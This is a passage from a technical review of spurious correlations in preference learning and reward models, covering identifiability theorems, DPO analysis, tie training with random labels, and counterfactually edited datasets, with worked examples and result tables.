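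Experiments on artificial data mostly agreed with the theory. When every example underwent every one-property shift, the correlation between learned and real properties was 0.99. With one random shift per example, the correlation stayed at 0.99 for six properties but fell to between 0.82 and 0.88 for twenty. In pictures of moving balls, one-property shifts gave correlations above 0.97, and two-property shifts gave correlations between 0.71 and 0.93.

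### Do one-token edits meet the assumptions?

Text mostly doesn't meet the assumptions of either theorem. Both require the underlying properties to be continuous and fully determined from the data. A fixed vocabulary and a length limit allow only finitely many responses, which is too few to give each value of a continuous property its own response. Truth is also usually not continuous, since most claims are either true or false. This may be only a technical obstacle, because a fine enough discrete scale behaves much like a continuous one, but neither theorem covers the discrete case.

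Even with the continuity problem set aside, the same token edit has different effects in different sentences. Ahuja and colleagues assume that every example, or at least every neighbourhood of similar examples, undergoes the same shifts. Swapping "Sydney" for "Canberra" has the opposite effect on truth when the sentence contains "not", so a learner that grouped edits by the tokens involved would treat two opposite shifts as one.

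The other assumptions don't fit single-token substitutions much better. Locatello and colleagues assume that the number of changed factors is constant, but swapping one city for another changes several properties, while swapping "big" for "large" changes hardly any. They also assume that the factors are independent, but complete answers tend to be long. Without insertions or deletions, the shifts can't span the space, because substitutions never change a response's length in tokens.

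Neither theorem involves preferences. At best, a reward model would have a separate number for truth, on an unknown scale and with no indication that it represents truth. It would still have to learn from labels how much weight to give each number, and gradient descent produces different weights when the scales differ.

### Causal conditions for preference data

In *Preference Learning for AI Alignment*, Kobalczyk and van der Schaar (2025) start from the labels instead, using the framework of drug trials. The treatment is the prompt and the two responses that a labeller sees, and the outcome is the label. Each labeller also has a potential outcome, L(x; y, y′), for every prompt x and pair of responses y and y′ they might have seen. Almost all of these are unobserved, but three assumptions together allow averages of the observed labels to substitute for them.

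Consistency means that the recorded label is the one the person would give to that pair. A misclick would violate this. Unconfoundedness means that which pairs a person sees is unrelated to how that person would judge them. This fails easily when people write their own prompts. For example, medical experts ask about niche topics, get answers full of jargon, and like jargon more than other people do, so their labels are a poor guide to what a layperson would prefer on the same topics. Positivity means that every combination of prompt and responses has some chance of appearing.

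Shrinking the edit to one token does not help satisfy unconfoundedness, because it does not control who judges the responses. Positivity cannot realistically hold for raw text, because there are too many possible responses. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar therefore replace it with two assumptions about latent factors, the underlying properties of the text. Latent sufficiency means that the text affects the reward only through these factors. Latent positivity means that every combination of factor values, for the prompt and both responses, has some chance of appearing. One can then predict the label for a new pair from old pairs with the same factor values.

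Capital-city questions with famous wrong answers violate latent positivity, because no answer is both true and famous. A dataset made entirely of perfect one-property edits also violates it, because no pair differs in two properties. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar still recommend collecting pairs that differ in a single latent factor, so that developers can attribute the preference directly to that factor. The recommendation is compatible with their assumptions, which they describe as sufficient but not strictly necessary. If the Bradley–Terry model holds, score differences from one-property edits can be added to get the differences for pairs that nobody has compared.

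They tested what happens when latent positivity nearly fails, using UltraFeedback, where each response has scores from 0 to 5 for truthfulness and instruction following. They replaced the original labels with ones computed from a known reward, ¼ × truthfulness + ¾ × instruction following. Then they built four training sets of 15,000 pairs, varying the correlation between the two responses' difference in truthfulness and their difference in instruction following. The reward models were small networks on top of a frozen language model, and they received the texts and labels but not the scores. One test used pairs with the same correlation as in training. A second test used only pairs in which the more truthful response followed instructions less well, which gave a correlation of −0.8.

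| Correlation in training | Accuracy, same correlation | Accuracy, reversed correlation |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 69.3% | 64.5% |
| 0.3 | 68.3% | 62.0% |
| 0.6 | 67.8% | 59.7% |
| 0.9 | 67.6% | 57.8% |

A developer who looked only at the middle column would see almost nothing wrong. The correlation across UltraFeedback is 0.63, so the third row is probably the closest to ordinary practice. Even with no correlation in training, accuracy was 4.8 points lower on the reversed pairs, about half of the 9.8-point gap at a correlation of 0.9. These pairs are somewhat harder in themselves, presumably because the two factors partly cancel and leave smaller differences in reward.

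Kobalczyk and van der Schaar describe the decline as a statistical difficulty rather than a strict failure of identifiability. If the two factors' score differences are jointly normal with correlation ρ, the factors conflict on a fraction ½ − arcsin(ρ)/π of pairs, which is 50% at ρ = 0 and still 14% at ρ = 0.9. With error-free labels, only these conflicting pairs provide information about the factors' relative weights, because any two positive weights correctly predict the rest. Unlimited data would contain enough conflicting pairs, but 15,000 pairs evidently didn't.

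Their other experiment used an extended version of HH-RLHF, a dataset from the AI company Anthropic, in which every pair has one label for helpfulness and one for harmlessness. In the case with no overlap, the training data contained only helpfulness labels for one type of prompt and only harmlessness labels for the other, and three different model designs all scored below 55% on the mismatched combinations. One design used adversarial training, which penalises internal features that reveal which objective a label came from. This design was useful only when the training data included some mismatched pairs. It scored 53.5% with none, 58.9% when a tenth of the pairs were mismatched and 63.7% when half were.

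### Theorems for reward models

A reward model may not need to separate every factor. Ng, Blöbaum and colleagues (2025), in *Debiasing Reward Models by Representation Learning with Guarantees*, try only to separate the spurious factors from the rest. They assume that the prompt and response are an invertible function of the hidden factors, and that developers can observe a surrogate for the spurious attribute, such as response length. Factors that are statistically independent of the surrogate count as non-spurious. Every event that depends on the spurious factors must also become more or less likely under some change in the surrogate.

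Under these conditions, a model that matches the distribution of the data recovers the non-spurious factors up to an invertible transformation. The learned features contain all the information in those factors and none from the spurious ones, but they may mix the factors together. For example, one feature could be the sum of truth and tone, and another their difference. A reward model trained on these features can't use the spurious factors, but it could still reward tone instead of truth.

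In the Canberra case, the definition of "spurious" can lead the model to discard truth. A developer worried about fame might use the familiarity of the city's name as the surrogate. But if the true answer is always the less famous city, truth isn't independent of familiarity, so it counts as spurious. The theorem needs a surrogate for fame that is independent of truth, and these data don't contain one.

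Ng and colleagues also consider the case where nobody can name the spurious attribute. They assume several labellers, each with a reward that is linear in some of the factors, and enough variety in their weights. They model these rewards as noisy numbers, not as choices between responses. Their theorem shows that the factors all the labellers use can then be recovered as a group, again up to an invertible transformation. This group matches the non-spurious factors only if every labeller uses all the non-spurious factors and no spurious factor influences every labeller. Ng and colleagues acknowledge that a spurious factor shared by all labellers would be indistinguishable from a real one. Agreement with the labeller's own beliefs seems to be such a factor.

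Their experiments use a surrogate. On artificial data, the learned and real non-spurious factors predicted each other with an average R² of 0.83, where 1 would be perfect. They also trained reward models on question-and-answer pairs in which "Yes, you are right." usually accompanied the correct answer, then weakened that link in the test data. In the worst test condition, their method was right 63% of the time, compared with 47% for an ordinary reward model.

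*Factored Causal Representation Learning for Robust Reward Modeling in RLHF* (Yang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) proves a similar result using environments, which are conditions that differ only in how the spurious factors behave. The text must again be an invertible function of its factors. The reward must depend only on the relevant factors, which must also be the most compact summary sufficient to predict it. If the learned features have the same distribution in every environment and are sufficient to predict the reward, they match the relevant factors up to an invertible transformation.

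The proof is by contradiction. If the learned features depended on a spurious factor, their distribution would differ between at least two environments, which would violate the first requirement. If the features merged two values of the relevant factors, they would be a more compact summary that still predicted the reward, which would violate the last requirement.

The theorem assumes much of what one would want to prove, because it starts from features that are already the same across environments. CausalRM, the training method Yang and colleagues propose, doesn't use environments. It splits the model's internal representation into two parts, computes the reward from one, and trains the other to be useless for predicting labels. But a spurious feature that predicts the training labels is just as useful for prediction as a genuine one, so this training should push both into the part that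 determines the reward. A penalty on the amount of information in that part counteracts this somewhat, but it doesn't distinguish genuine features from spurious ones.

The paper's intervention experiment is more persuasive and is close to a one-token test. Yang and colleagues took solutions to mathematics problems and replaced only the final answer, using 100 pairs in each direction from each of seven datasets. When a wrong answer replaced a correct one, a standard reward model lowered its score in 65.0% of cases and CausalRM in 86.1%. When a correct answer replaced a wrong one, the standard model raised its score in 63.7% of cases and CausalRM in 86.6%.

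Testing both directions helps separate correctness from consistency. Putting a wrong answer at the end of a correct solution makes the answer both false and inconsistent with the working above, so either could explain the lower score. Putting the correct answer at the end of a faulty solution makes the answer true but usually inconsistent with the working. A model that scored only consistency would tend to give a lower score in both cases. CausalRM's results are hard to explain that way, regardless of whether one accepts the theorem.

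### Should any single token predict the label?

Another approach is to analyze the tokens themselves instead of hidden factors. In *Competency Problems*, Gardner, Merrill and colleagues (2021) argue that in a task that requires understanding language, no single word should carry information about the label on its own. "Amazing" usually appears in positive film reviews, but a competent reader knows about negation and sarcasm and wouldn't judge a review by that word alone. They call a task with two possible labels a competency problem if the probability of each label given any single feature is exactly 0.5, and they consider any departure from this spurious.

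Real datasets depart from it because people write and select the examples. Gardner and colleagues model this by supposing that a person who comes across a word with the "wrong" label discards the example with probability r and draws another. The word then appears with the favoured label with probability 1/(2 − r), which is 67% when r is 0.5. Collecting more data the same way leaves this percentage unchanged and only makes the bias easier to detect. In SNLI, a dataset about whether one sentence follows from another, they found many words with detectable biases. A model trained on SNLI had learned these biases. Given only a single word, it assigned the associated label a probability up to 14.7 percentage points higher for the most biased words than for the least biased.

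They then ask whether small edits can remove the bias. An editor changes an example from the biased dataset and relabels the result. Under strong independence assumptions, and if the original data were biased, a word becomes uninformative in the edited examples in only two cases. Either every edit adds the word where it was missing and removes it where it was present, which is absurd for language, or the edits change the label exactly half the time.

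Half is the right rate because it removes the bias. For example, a word might appear with positive labels 67% of the time before an editor changes other words in the texts. If every edit reverses the label, the word's rate becomes 33%, which reverses the bias. If half the edits reverse the label, the rate becomes 50%, the average of 67% and 33%.

Gardner and colleagues say that human edits can't realistically satisfy the independence assumptions, so they offer the result as a guideline. It fits two existing sets of edits well. In BoolQ, a dataset of yes/no questions, 43% of edits changed the label for the median word, and nearly all the detectable word biases disappeared. In IMDb film reviews, every edit changed the label, and the biases looked much the same as before. Edits by programs that insert errors into good responses resemble the IMDb edits, since every one is supposed to make the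 response worse.

### Uninformative and irrelevant are different

In *Informativeness and Invariance*, Eisenstein (2022) replies that this definition conflates two ideas. A word is uninformative if knowing that it is present doesn't help predict the label, and irrelevant if changing it wouldn't change the label. Eisenstein uses a toy grammar for restaurant reviews to show that neither property implies the other.

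Suppose 80% of the reviews that mention pizza are positive and 80% of those that mention sushi are negative. The word "pizza" is then informative about sentiment, but replacing it with "sushi" in "the pizza was delicious" doesn't make the review negative. Now suppose that positive reviews are split evenly between "is delicious" and "isn't disappointing", and negative ones between "is disappointing" and "isn't delicious". "Delicious" and "isn't" each appear equally often in positive and negative reviews, so neither word is informative on its own, yet changing either one reverses the review's sentiment.

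Every word is uninformative only if the grammar is exactly balanced, and larger grammars need more such balances, so Eisenstein expects this to be extremely rare in real language. Words like "pizza" predict the label without affecting it, and theirs are the correlations worth removing. Frequencies alone can't identify them, so Eisenstein concludes that any useful definition of "spurious" requires knowledge of the subject. *Are All Spurious Features in Natural Language Alike?* (2022) adds that features that do affect the label are more common in language tasks, so training a model to ignore every correlated feature would often be a mistake.

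Edited pairs also require outside knowledge. The survey *Causal Inference in Natural Language Processing* (2021) distinguishes invariance tests, which change something that shouldn't affect the label, from sensitivity tests, which make the smallest change that should reverse it. A one-token pair can serve as either, and someone who understands the subject has to decide which.

Balancing tokens is still worthwhile for preference data, and one-token pairs make it easier. Shared tokens appear equally often in the chosen and rejected responses, so only the swapped tokens can predict the label. Suppose each name in a set of city-swapping pairs wins as often as it loses, and a reward u depends only on the name. Averaged over all the pairs, u(chosen) − u(rejected) is zero, because each name's score is added as often as it is subtracted. The Bradley–Terry loss is a convex function of this difference,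 so the average loss is at least its value at zero, ln 2 ≈ 0.693, which a model can achieve by giving every response the same score.

So no fixed property of the name can lower the loss by itself, whether it is familiarity, spelling, length in tokens, or something nobody thought to measure. Properties that depend on the rest of the text can still lower the loss, such as truth or agreement with the labeller's beliefs. So can a rule that scores the less famous city higher when the question is about capitals and the more famous one higher when it is about size. That rule gets both Australian questions right, but it would score Paris below a less famous city as the capital of France.

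## Theory: why irrelevant features gain weight, and what tied pairs add

Most preference data are not balanced in this way. If true answers also tend to be more formal, the responses that labellers choose will be more formal on average, even if no labeller cares about formality. A reward model that learns to reward both truth and formality will overrate formal falsehoods. Moya, Semendinger and colleagues (2026) argue in *Spurious Correlation Learning in Preference Optimization* that training generally gives weight to such features, however much data developers collect, and propose tied pairs as a remedy.

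### Where training settles

Their analysis concerns DPO, which scores a response by its log-probability relative to a reference model. They assume that the trained model and the reference model both give each response a probability proportional to e raised to a weighted sum of its features φ, each model with its own weights. If θ is the change in weights from the reference model, the reward of a response is βθ·φ plus a term that cancels within a pair. With β = 1 and reference weights of zero, this is the linear reward model from before, so the results apply to reward models too.

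In this section, Δφ always means the chosen response's features minus the rejected one's. Writing E for the average over unlimited pairs, the slope of the loss is

−β E[(1 − σ(βθ·Δφ)) Δφ].

Near zero, σ(z) is close to ½ + z/4, with an error below 0.02 as long as z stays between −1 and 1. Substituting this gives

slope ≈ −(β/2)μ + (β²/4)Σθ,

where μ = E[Δφ] is the average feature difference and Σ = E[Δφ Δφᵀ] is the matrix that measured coverage earlier. Training settles where the slope is zero, which is where

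Σθ = (2/β)μ.

Take one intended feature, c, and one spurious feature, s. Scale them so that each has an average squared difference of 1, and let ρ be the average product of the two differences. The spurious weight is then

θ(s) = (2/β) × (μ(s) − ρμ(c)) / (1 − ρ²).

Moya and colleagues interpret this as two ways a spurious feature gains weight. One is a mean difference, where chosen responses have more of the feature than rejected ones, so μ(s) isn't zero. The other is leakage, where the feature correlates with an intended one, so ρ isn't zero. They prove that if either condition holds, the spurious weight is "generically" nonzero, meaning that the exceptions form a set of measure zero among all possible combinations of μ and Σ.

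Thornley, Semendinger and Moya (2026) put it more strongly in a forum post about the result, *Tie training can make DPO/RLHF-trained AIs generalize better*. They say their theorems and experiments suggest that preference training makes AI systems care about every feature that correlates with true value in the training data, even if no pair is mislabelled and the data are unlimited.

### A labeller who ignores formality

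A small example shows what is wrong with the stronger claim. Suppose every pair contains one true response and one false one, and the true one is more formal in 80% of pairs. The differences in truth and formality are each 1 or −1, and ρ is 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.6. The labeller follows the Bradley–Terry model with a weight of 1 on truth and 0 on formality, so the true response wins 73.1% of the time and μ(c) = 0.731 − 0.269 = 0.462. The chosen response is more formal in 63.9% of pairs, so μ(s) = 0.277.

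Both routes contribute, since neither μ(s) nor ρ is zero. With β = 1, the mean difference contributes 2 × 0.277 / 0.64 = 0.87 to the weight on formality, and leakage contributes −2 × 0.6 × 0.462 / 0.64 = −0.87, so the total is zero.

This isn't a coincidence of the numbers chosen. Call the labeller's weights θ†, and let D be the feature difference between two responses A and B before anyone has labelled them. The probability that A wins minus the probability that B wins is 2σ(θ†·D) − 1, or roughly θ†·D/2. Averaging D times this quantity gives

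μ ≈ ½Σθ†.

Substituting into Σθ = (2/β)μ gives θ ≈ θ†/β, so the learned reward βθ·φ has the labeller's weights, including the zeros. The same result holds without the approximation, because at the labeller's weights the model predicts the right percentage for every pair, and no other prediction has a lower average loss. If Σ is invertible, as the theorem assumes, any other weights have a higher average loss.

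The theorem still holds, because its proof allows for this case. In the proof, a mean difference can leave the spurious weight at zero only through "exact cancellation". A Bradley–Terry labeller who ignores the spurious features produces exactly the μ that cancels, although cancellation would have probability zero if μ and Σ were drawn at random.

For such labellers, each route on its own is a sign that the labeller uses the feature. If truth and formality are uncorrelated and the chosen responses are still more formal, the labeller must like formality. If the two are positively correlated but the chosen responses are no more formal than the rejected ones, the labeller must dislike formality, so a negative weight is correct.

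### What prevents the cancellation

The cancellation happens only if the labeller ignores the spurious feature, the model can measure everything the labeller responds to, labelling mistakes follow the logistic rule, and training reaches the optimum. Real reward models probably don't fully meet any of these conditions.

The second requirement seems the hardest to meet, because a reward model can't check every fact. Suppose that in the example above the model misjudges which response is true in 20% of pairs, independently of everything else. Formality also points to the true response in 80% of pairs, so the two clues are equally good. The optimal weight on each is 0.41. Even though the labeller never considered formality and the data are unlimited, the model is right to use formality as long as new text resembles the training text.

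Labels that are always correct can also give weight to an irrelevant feature. Suppose the rejected response contains either one or three more false statements than the chosen one, equally often, and the chosen response is always one step more formal. The linearised formula then gives all the weight to formality, because the difference in formality is as constant as the label. The exact loss has no finite optimum, and gradient descent moves toward giving the two features equal weight. If the labeller's mistakes had followed a logistic model, they would have been more frequent on pairs that differ by one false statement than on pairs that differ by three, which would have shown that the number of false statements mattered. Programs that insert false statements and always label the original as better produce labels that lack this information.

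Stopping training early has a similar effect, because training starts in the direction of μ. Formality gains weight from the first step and loses it only later. In the linearised version of the first example, the weight on formality peaks at about 0.22, when the weight on truth is 0.56, and then falls toward zero.

Most of the experiments in Moya and colleagues contain at least one of these departures. In their main description of the linear data, the simulated labeller gives weight to the spurious features too, so a model that learns those weights has correctly learned what the labeller's choices depend on. Other runs have no labeller and draw the feature differences directly, around an average the experimenters chose. A reward-model test uses only three kinds of comparison, and the spurious feature changes in the same pairs as one of the intended features, so no amount of such data could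 separate the two.

In one set of linear runs, the labeller responds only to the intended features. The spurious weights rose above the theoretical prediction, then drifted down, but were still above it when training stopped after 15,000 steps. The paper attributes the gap to scores growing too large for the linear approximation. The cancellation would also produce a rise followed by a decline, and with 10,000 pairs some weight would remain by chance.

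Another set, designed to show that more data doesn't help, also has labels that depend only on the intended features. Accuracy after the spurious features changed sign levelled off just below chance as the training set grew to 50,000 pairs. In this set, the experimenters capped the overall size of the weights at 1. A cap can prevent the cancellation, because spreading weight over correlated features separates the scores more for the same total size. But the cap probably doesn't fully explain the below-chance accuracy. If each intended feature has one spurious partner with a correlation of 0.75, as in the listed settings, and the features are Gaussian with equal variances, a cap gives the partner at most 0.75 times the intended feature's weight, which would leave accuracy above chance.

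The claim about faultless labels and unlimited data is therefore true in some settings but false in the one that reward modelling usually assumes. It is more useful as a practical warning, since no reward model measures truth perfectly. If a spurious feature has weight at the optimum, more pairs from the same source only bring training closer to that optimum. The harm appears when the correlation no longer holds in new text, and to a first approximation it is proportional to the spurious weight times the change in μ(s).

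Evidence from language models is mixed. Shuieh, Singhal and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing Robustness to Spurious Correlations in Post-Training Language Models*, compared DPO with two other training methods while varying the degree of spurious correlation between 10% and 90%. Performance often, but not always, fell at the higher level, and DPO was relatively robust on mathematical reasoning.

### Tied pairs with random labels

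The remedy is to add pairs of equally good responses that differ in spurious features, and to choose the "winner" of each pair by a coin flip. The model then trains on these tied pairs with the same loss as on the other pairs.

Over many tied pairs, random labels move the model toward scoring both answers equally because of the shape of the loss. Suppose the model scores the formal version of an answer 1 higher than an equally good informal version. The loss averages 0.813 over the two possible labels, whereas equal scores would give 0.693. The gap shrinks because the label that contradicts the model produces a larger gradient than the label that agrees with it.

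In the equation for the optimum, the ties add nothing to μ because their random labels make the average feature difference zero. The intended features don't differ within a tied pair, so the ties add to Σ only in entries that involve spurious features alone. Moya and colleagues describe this as adding curvature only along spurious directions. The loss on the ties rises as the spurious weights move away from zero and stays flat as the intended weights change. An ordinary penalty on large weights would shrink the intended weights too.

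Let α be the fraction of ordinary pairs in the mixture, λ the average squared difference of each spurious feature in those pairs, and v the same quantity in the ties. If the spurious features are uncorrelated with one another, the spurious weights shrink to at most

αλ / (αλ + (1 − α)v)

of their former size. With 30% ties and v five times λ, the factor is 0.7 / (0.7 + 1.5) = 0.32, so the spurious weights fall to about a third. If the ties differ no more than ordinary pairs do, the factor is only 0.7. The bound also depends on a stability condition, which says that adding the ties doesn't strengthen the pull toward the spurious features.

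The model in the earlier example misreads truth in 20% of pairs and gives truth and formality weights of 0.41 each. Adding 30% ties with v = 5λ changes the weights to 0.51 for truth and 0.12 for formality. The weight on truth rises because formality now contributes less to predicting the same preferences. Moya and colleagues found the same pattern in their linear simulations. As they added ties, the weights on the intended features moved closer to those learned with no spurious features present, and the distance between the two fell to about a fifth of its original value.

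### A synonym swap as a tie

One-token edits are a convenient way to make tied pairs. "Canberra is a large city" and "Canberra is a big city" usually differ in a single token and are about equally true and useful, but "big" is the more familiar word.

The capital question fixed only the difference between the weights on truth and familiarity, at 1.5. The tied pair "big" and "large" has a feature difference of (0, 1), and fitting its random labels requires a reward difference of zero. To fit both kinds of pair, the familiarity weight must therefore be 0 and the truth weight 1.5. With these weights, the model would now also prefer Sydney as the answer to the largest-city question.

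The labeller in that example actually had weights of 2 and 0.5, so the tie did not reveal the operative reason. The developer used the tie to tell the model that familiarity shouldn't count. Ties state part of the intended reason, so their value depends on how well the developer judges what is irrelevant.

The calculation also assumes that the familiarity of adjectives and of city names is one feature with one weight. A neural network may represent them separately, so it could learn to score "big" and "large" equally and still score obscure cities higher than familiar ones.

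A tied pair that varies length has to differ by an optional word, because substituting one token for another leaves the length unchanged. For example, "The guide said that Canberra is the capital" is one token longer than "The guide said Canberra is the capital" but hardly differs in quality.

Many synonyms are not interchangeable. "My big sister" and "my large sister" mean different things, and labelling such pairs at random teaches the model that the difference doesn't matter. Moya and colleagues analyse these near-ties by letting the intended features differ at random, with variance τ². This adds (1 − α)τ²/α to the curvature for the intended weights. With 30% ties (α = 0.7) and τ² = 0.1, the extra curvature is 0.04. If the intended feature has a variance of 1 in ordinary pairs and doesn't correlate with the spurious ones, its weight shrinks by about 4%, or by 30% at τ² = 1.

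Errors that follow a pattern cause a different problem. Suppose the more familiar word in each tied pair is always less accurate by 0.2 on the truth scale. To give the two words equal reward, the model has to put positive weight on familiarity. Training on these ties and the capital question leads to weights of 1.875 for truth and 0.375 for familiarity.

The problem is even worse when the labeller who declares a tie can't see the difference. Canberra received its name in March 1913, but a labeller who doesn't know this may well call "March" and "May" equally good. The two responses look equally convincing, though only one is true. Assigning coin-flip labels to such pairs reduces the weight on truth without changing the weight on looking convincing. As with ordinary labels, someone has to look up the answers to avoid this.

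### Hotels and a small neural network

Moya and colleagues tested ties on Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, a small language model from Meta, which had to choose the better of two hotels for a user. A formula based on price, distance, star rating and amenities determined each hotel's true utility, and the label always went to the hotel with the higher utility. Seven other details, including street number, building age and lobby size, had no effect on utility but had a correlation of 0.99 with it in training. Because the correlation is so high, the data barely separate the two sets of features, and the model is unlikely to learn to tell them apart in one pass through 5,000 pairs.

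The ties were pairs of hotels with nearly equal utility. In the "informative" version, one hotel, chosen at random, received the best possible irrelevant details and the other received the worst. In the "non-informative" version, the irrelevant details still followed utility, so they hardly differed between the two hotels. Ties made up 30% of the mixture.

| Training data | Same correlation | No correlation | Reversed correlation |
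|---|---|---|---|
| No ties | 92.25% | 74.00% | 64.20% |
| Informative ties | 92.40% | 82.85% | 86.70% |
| Non-informative ties | 91.20% | 81.85% | 76.90% |

Informative ties added 22.5 points on reversed pairs without reducing performance on familiar ones. Both kinds of tie enlarged the training set by the same amount, so extra data can't explain the ten-point gap between them on reversed pairs. In a separate sweep, the first 10% of ties added 11.4 points, about half the gain from a mixture that was 50% ties.

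The neural-network test hid the features more thoroughly by scrambling them together in the network's inputs. Each simulated item had a hidden quality that determined the labels. The features were ten noisy "causal" readings of that quality and several spurious ones, including a shortcut with a much smaller noise setting (0.15, against 1.0 for the causal readings). Without ties, accuracy on pairs with reversed correlations stayed at about 25% as the training set grew from 2,000 to 128,000 pairs. With 25% ties, it reached about 70%, though ties made little difference when the training set was small.

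This demonstrates the remedy much better than it demonstrates the theorem. The shortcut was a cleaner measure of quality than any causal reading, so a network trained to predict the labels would be expected to use it. In both tests, the experimenters also knew which features were irrelevant and could change them at will.

### Choosing which ties to use

Ties take effort to make and add to the cost of training, and some of them teach nothing. In October, Moya, Matlia and colleagues (2026), in *Selective Tie Learning*, worked out how much each one contributes. If m is the difference in reward that a trained model assigns to the two tied responses, the average push over both possible labels is

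(β/2) tanh(m/2) Δφ

in the direction that reduces m. A tie to which the model is already indifferent has m = 0 and no effect. If a reward model already scores "big" and "large" equally, another thousand such swaps would be wasted on it.

A tie's effect on the model's spurious reliance also depends on the tie's direction. Lowering the weight on one spurious feature can raise the weight on another that correlates with it, so some ties increase spurious reliance. Calculating the effect exactly requires knowing the spurious features and the curvature of the loss. Moya, Matlia and colleagues therefore propose a simpler method, in which one trains the model once without ties, scores every candidate tie, and keeps those with the largest absolute m. They prove that this is the best rule that uses only the scores if the ties' feature differences follow a Gaussian distribution with the same shape as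 in ordinary pairs. The expected benefit is proportional to m tanh(m/2), so a tie with m = 2 has about the same expected benefit as 12 ties with m = 0.5.

In linear simulations, 100 ties chosen this way gave the same accuracy on reversed pairs as about 300 chosen at random. The exact calculation did only slightly better than the rule that takes less compute. Tests on Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct used a new version of the hotel task and a safety task in which the safer response usually contained more blue-diamond emojis. Each tie in the safety task paired a safe response with the same response without its emojis. The experimenters selected 500 ties from a pool of 2,000.

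| Accuracy on reversed pairs | Hotels | Emojis |
|---|---|---|
| 500 random ties | 74.6% | 59.3% |
| 500 ties with the largest score differences | 92.1% | 68.4% |
| All 2,000 ties | 95.3% | 75.5% |

Without ties, the hotel model scored only 30.5% on reversed pairs. Adding all 2,000 ties barely changed accuracy on the original kind of pair for hotels (from 97.8% to 97.9%) but lowered it from 96.1% to 92.6% for emojis. Some loss is natural, because the emojis did predict the label in those data. A single run on a larger model, Qwen3-4B, showed the same advantage for selected ties.

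The cancellation doesn't apply in these tasks, even though the labels never depended on the spurious features. In the simulations, intended and spurious features are both noisy measurements of a hidden utility. In the hotel task, utility includes a random amount that is not in the hotel's description, and the irrelevant details usually correlate with total utility. The model can therefore learn something about quality from them that it could not learn from the relevant details.

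Accuracy can also improve while the model remains sensitive to the spurious feature, so a developer who looks only at accuracy may wrongly conclude that the model relies on that feature less. In one variant, Moya, Matlia and colleagues continued training the original hotel model instead of starting afresh. Using all 2,000 ties raised accuracy from 73.4% to 86.9% on hotels whose irrelevant details were uncorrelated with utility. But it also raised the average squared reward difference between held-out hotels that differed only in those details, from 27.4 to 32.8. After fresh training, that difference was 0.48.

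All of these ties came from editing a spurious feature that the experimenters had already identified. RRM, a training method for reward models, doesn't require identifying the feature first, because it treats two responses written for other prompts as tied. Such responses usually differ in content as well as style, so the theory doesn't cover them.

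## Controlled experiments: models trained on edited or confounded data

It is usually hard to tell whether a reward model has learned the right reason for a preference, because nobody knows exactly why the labellers chose as they did. Researchers can avoid this problem by setting the reason themselves, either by editing text to change a known property or by computing labels from a known formula, as in the hotel experiment. They can then test the model on cases where the right reason and a wrong one would lead to different preferences.

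### Edited film reviews

The editing approach comes from text classification. For *Learning the Difference that Makes a Difference with Counterfactually-Augmented Data*, Kaushik, Hovy and Lipton (2019) paid crowd workers to turn positive film reviews into negative ones, and negative into positive, without making unnecessary changes. They then trained classifiers on the originals and revisions together. The word "horror", for example, was more common in negative reviews, but workers had no reason to change it, so it appeared under both labels in each pair and stopped predicting sentiment.

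In early experiments, a simple word-counting classifier trained on 1,707 original reviews correctly classified 80.0% of original reviews but only 51.0% of revised ones, which is about chance. Training it on both kinds raised its accuracy to 83.7% on original reviews and 87.3% on revised ones. The combined data also helped with other kinds of text. BERT, an early pretrained language model, scored 85.1% on Amazon product reviews after training on the combined data, compared with 80.0% after training on the same number of unedited reviews.

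Two workers revised each review, and the positions they changed overlapped by only about a quarter on average. Evidently, many different edits can reverse a review's sentiment, so a single edit shows one change that reverses the label, but not everything the label depends on.

Kaushik and colleagues also collected edits for SNLI, the dataset about whether one sentence follows from another, but these did not show the same benefit. *Counterfactually-Augmented SNLI Training Data Does Not Yield Better Generalization Than Unaugmented Data* (Huang, Liu and Bowman, 2020) compared training RoBERTa, a successor to BERT, on 8,300 examples made up of originals and their edits with training it on 8,300 unedited examples. The edited data gave no advantage on MNLI, a dataset for the same task with more varied text. Adding the edits to the 1,700 originals did improve results, but no more than adding new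 examples would have.

One test adds the phrase "and false is not true" to a sentence, which doesn't change its logical relation to other sentences. Models trained on the edited data did worse on this test than models trained on only the 1,700 originals. Huang and colleagues suspect that the edits strengthened an existing association between negation words and contradiction. Edited data are also repetitive, since most of each text is copied from an original. The edited set contained 42,500 distinct four-word sequences, compared with 60,200 in the unedited set.

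### When edits hide good features

Joshi and He (2021), in *An Investigation of the (In)effectiveness of Counterfactually Augmented Data*, offer an explanation. In their example, a lady stands next to her two children, who are eating a pizza, so it follows that "The two children near the lady are eating something". A worker changes "eating" to "drinking", and the sentence no longer follows. The number of children matters just as much, but the word "two" now appears once with each label, as "horror" did in the film reviews. A simple classifier would learn to ignore numbers and would miss the error if the sentence said "three children".

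They make this precise with a linear model. The label y is 1 or −1, equally often, and the features are

good features = yμ_r + noise
spurious features = yμ_s + noise,

where μ_r and μ_s are vectors of length 1 and the noise is Gaussian with variance 1. Least-squares regression on unlimited unedited data gives weights of μ_r/3 and μ_s/3, so the spurious features count as much as the good ones. The ideal weights are μ_r/2 and 0.

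An ideal edit moves every good feature to its average under the opposite label and leaves the spurious features unchanged. The spurious features then have no correlation with the label, and regression finds the ideal weights. But if workers edit only some of the good features, the others also lose their correlation with the label, so regression gives them zero weight too.

Joshi and He measure error as the average squared difference between a model's output and the ideal model's output, on new data where the spurious features are unrelated to the label. Training on unedited data gives an error of 1/6. They state that partial edits do worse than this whenever m is below about 0.767. However, their proof leaves out the correlation between the edited and unedited good features, which exists because both depend on the label. With that correlation restored, the error from partial edits is

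(1 − m) / (2(1 + m)),

which exceeds 1/6 only when m is below 1/2. If the edits cover a quarter of the signal, the error is 0.30, and if they cover three quarters, it is 0.07. The main conclusion survives, but edits don't have to cover as much as the paper suggests before they become worthwhile.

They then tested the idea on RoBERTa. They sorted the SNLI edits by type and built a training set for each type. Each set contained 700 original examples and an edited version of each one. The baseline was a set of unedited examples of similar size.

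| Training data | Word swaps | Insertions | Phrase swaps | Quantifiers | Negation | Deletions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unedited | 75.2% | 74.9% | 76.8% | 74.4% | 69.3% | 65.8% |
| Word swaps | 79.7% | 68.6% | 71.5% | 69.9% | 66.0% | 61.8% |
| Insertions | 67.8% | 79.3% | 70.5% | 66.3% | 55.0% | 69.8% |
| Phrase swaps | 77.1% | 76.4% | 75.3% | 71.3% | 66.8% | 70.2% |

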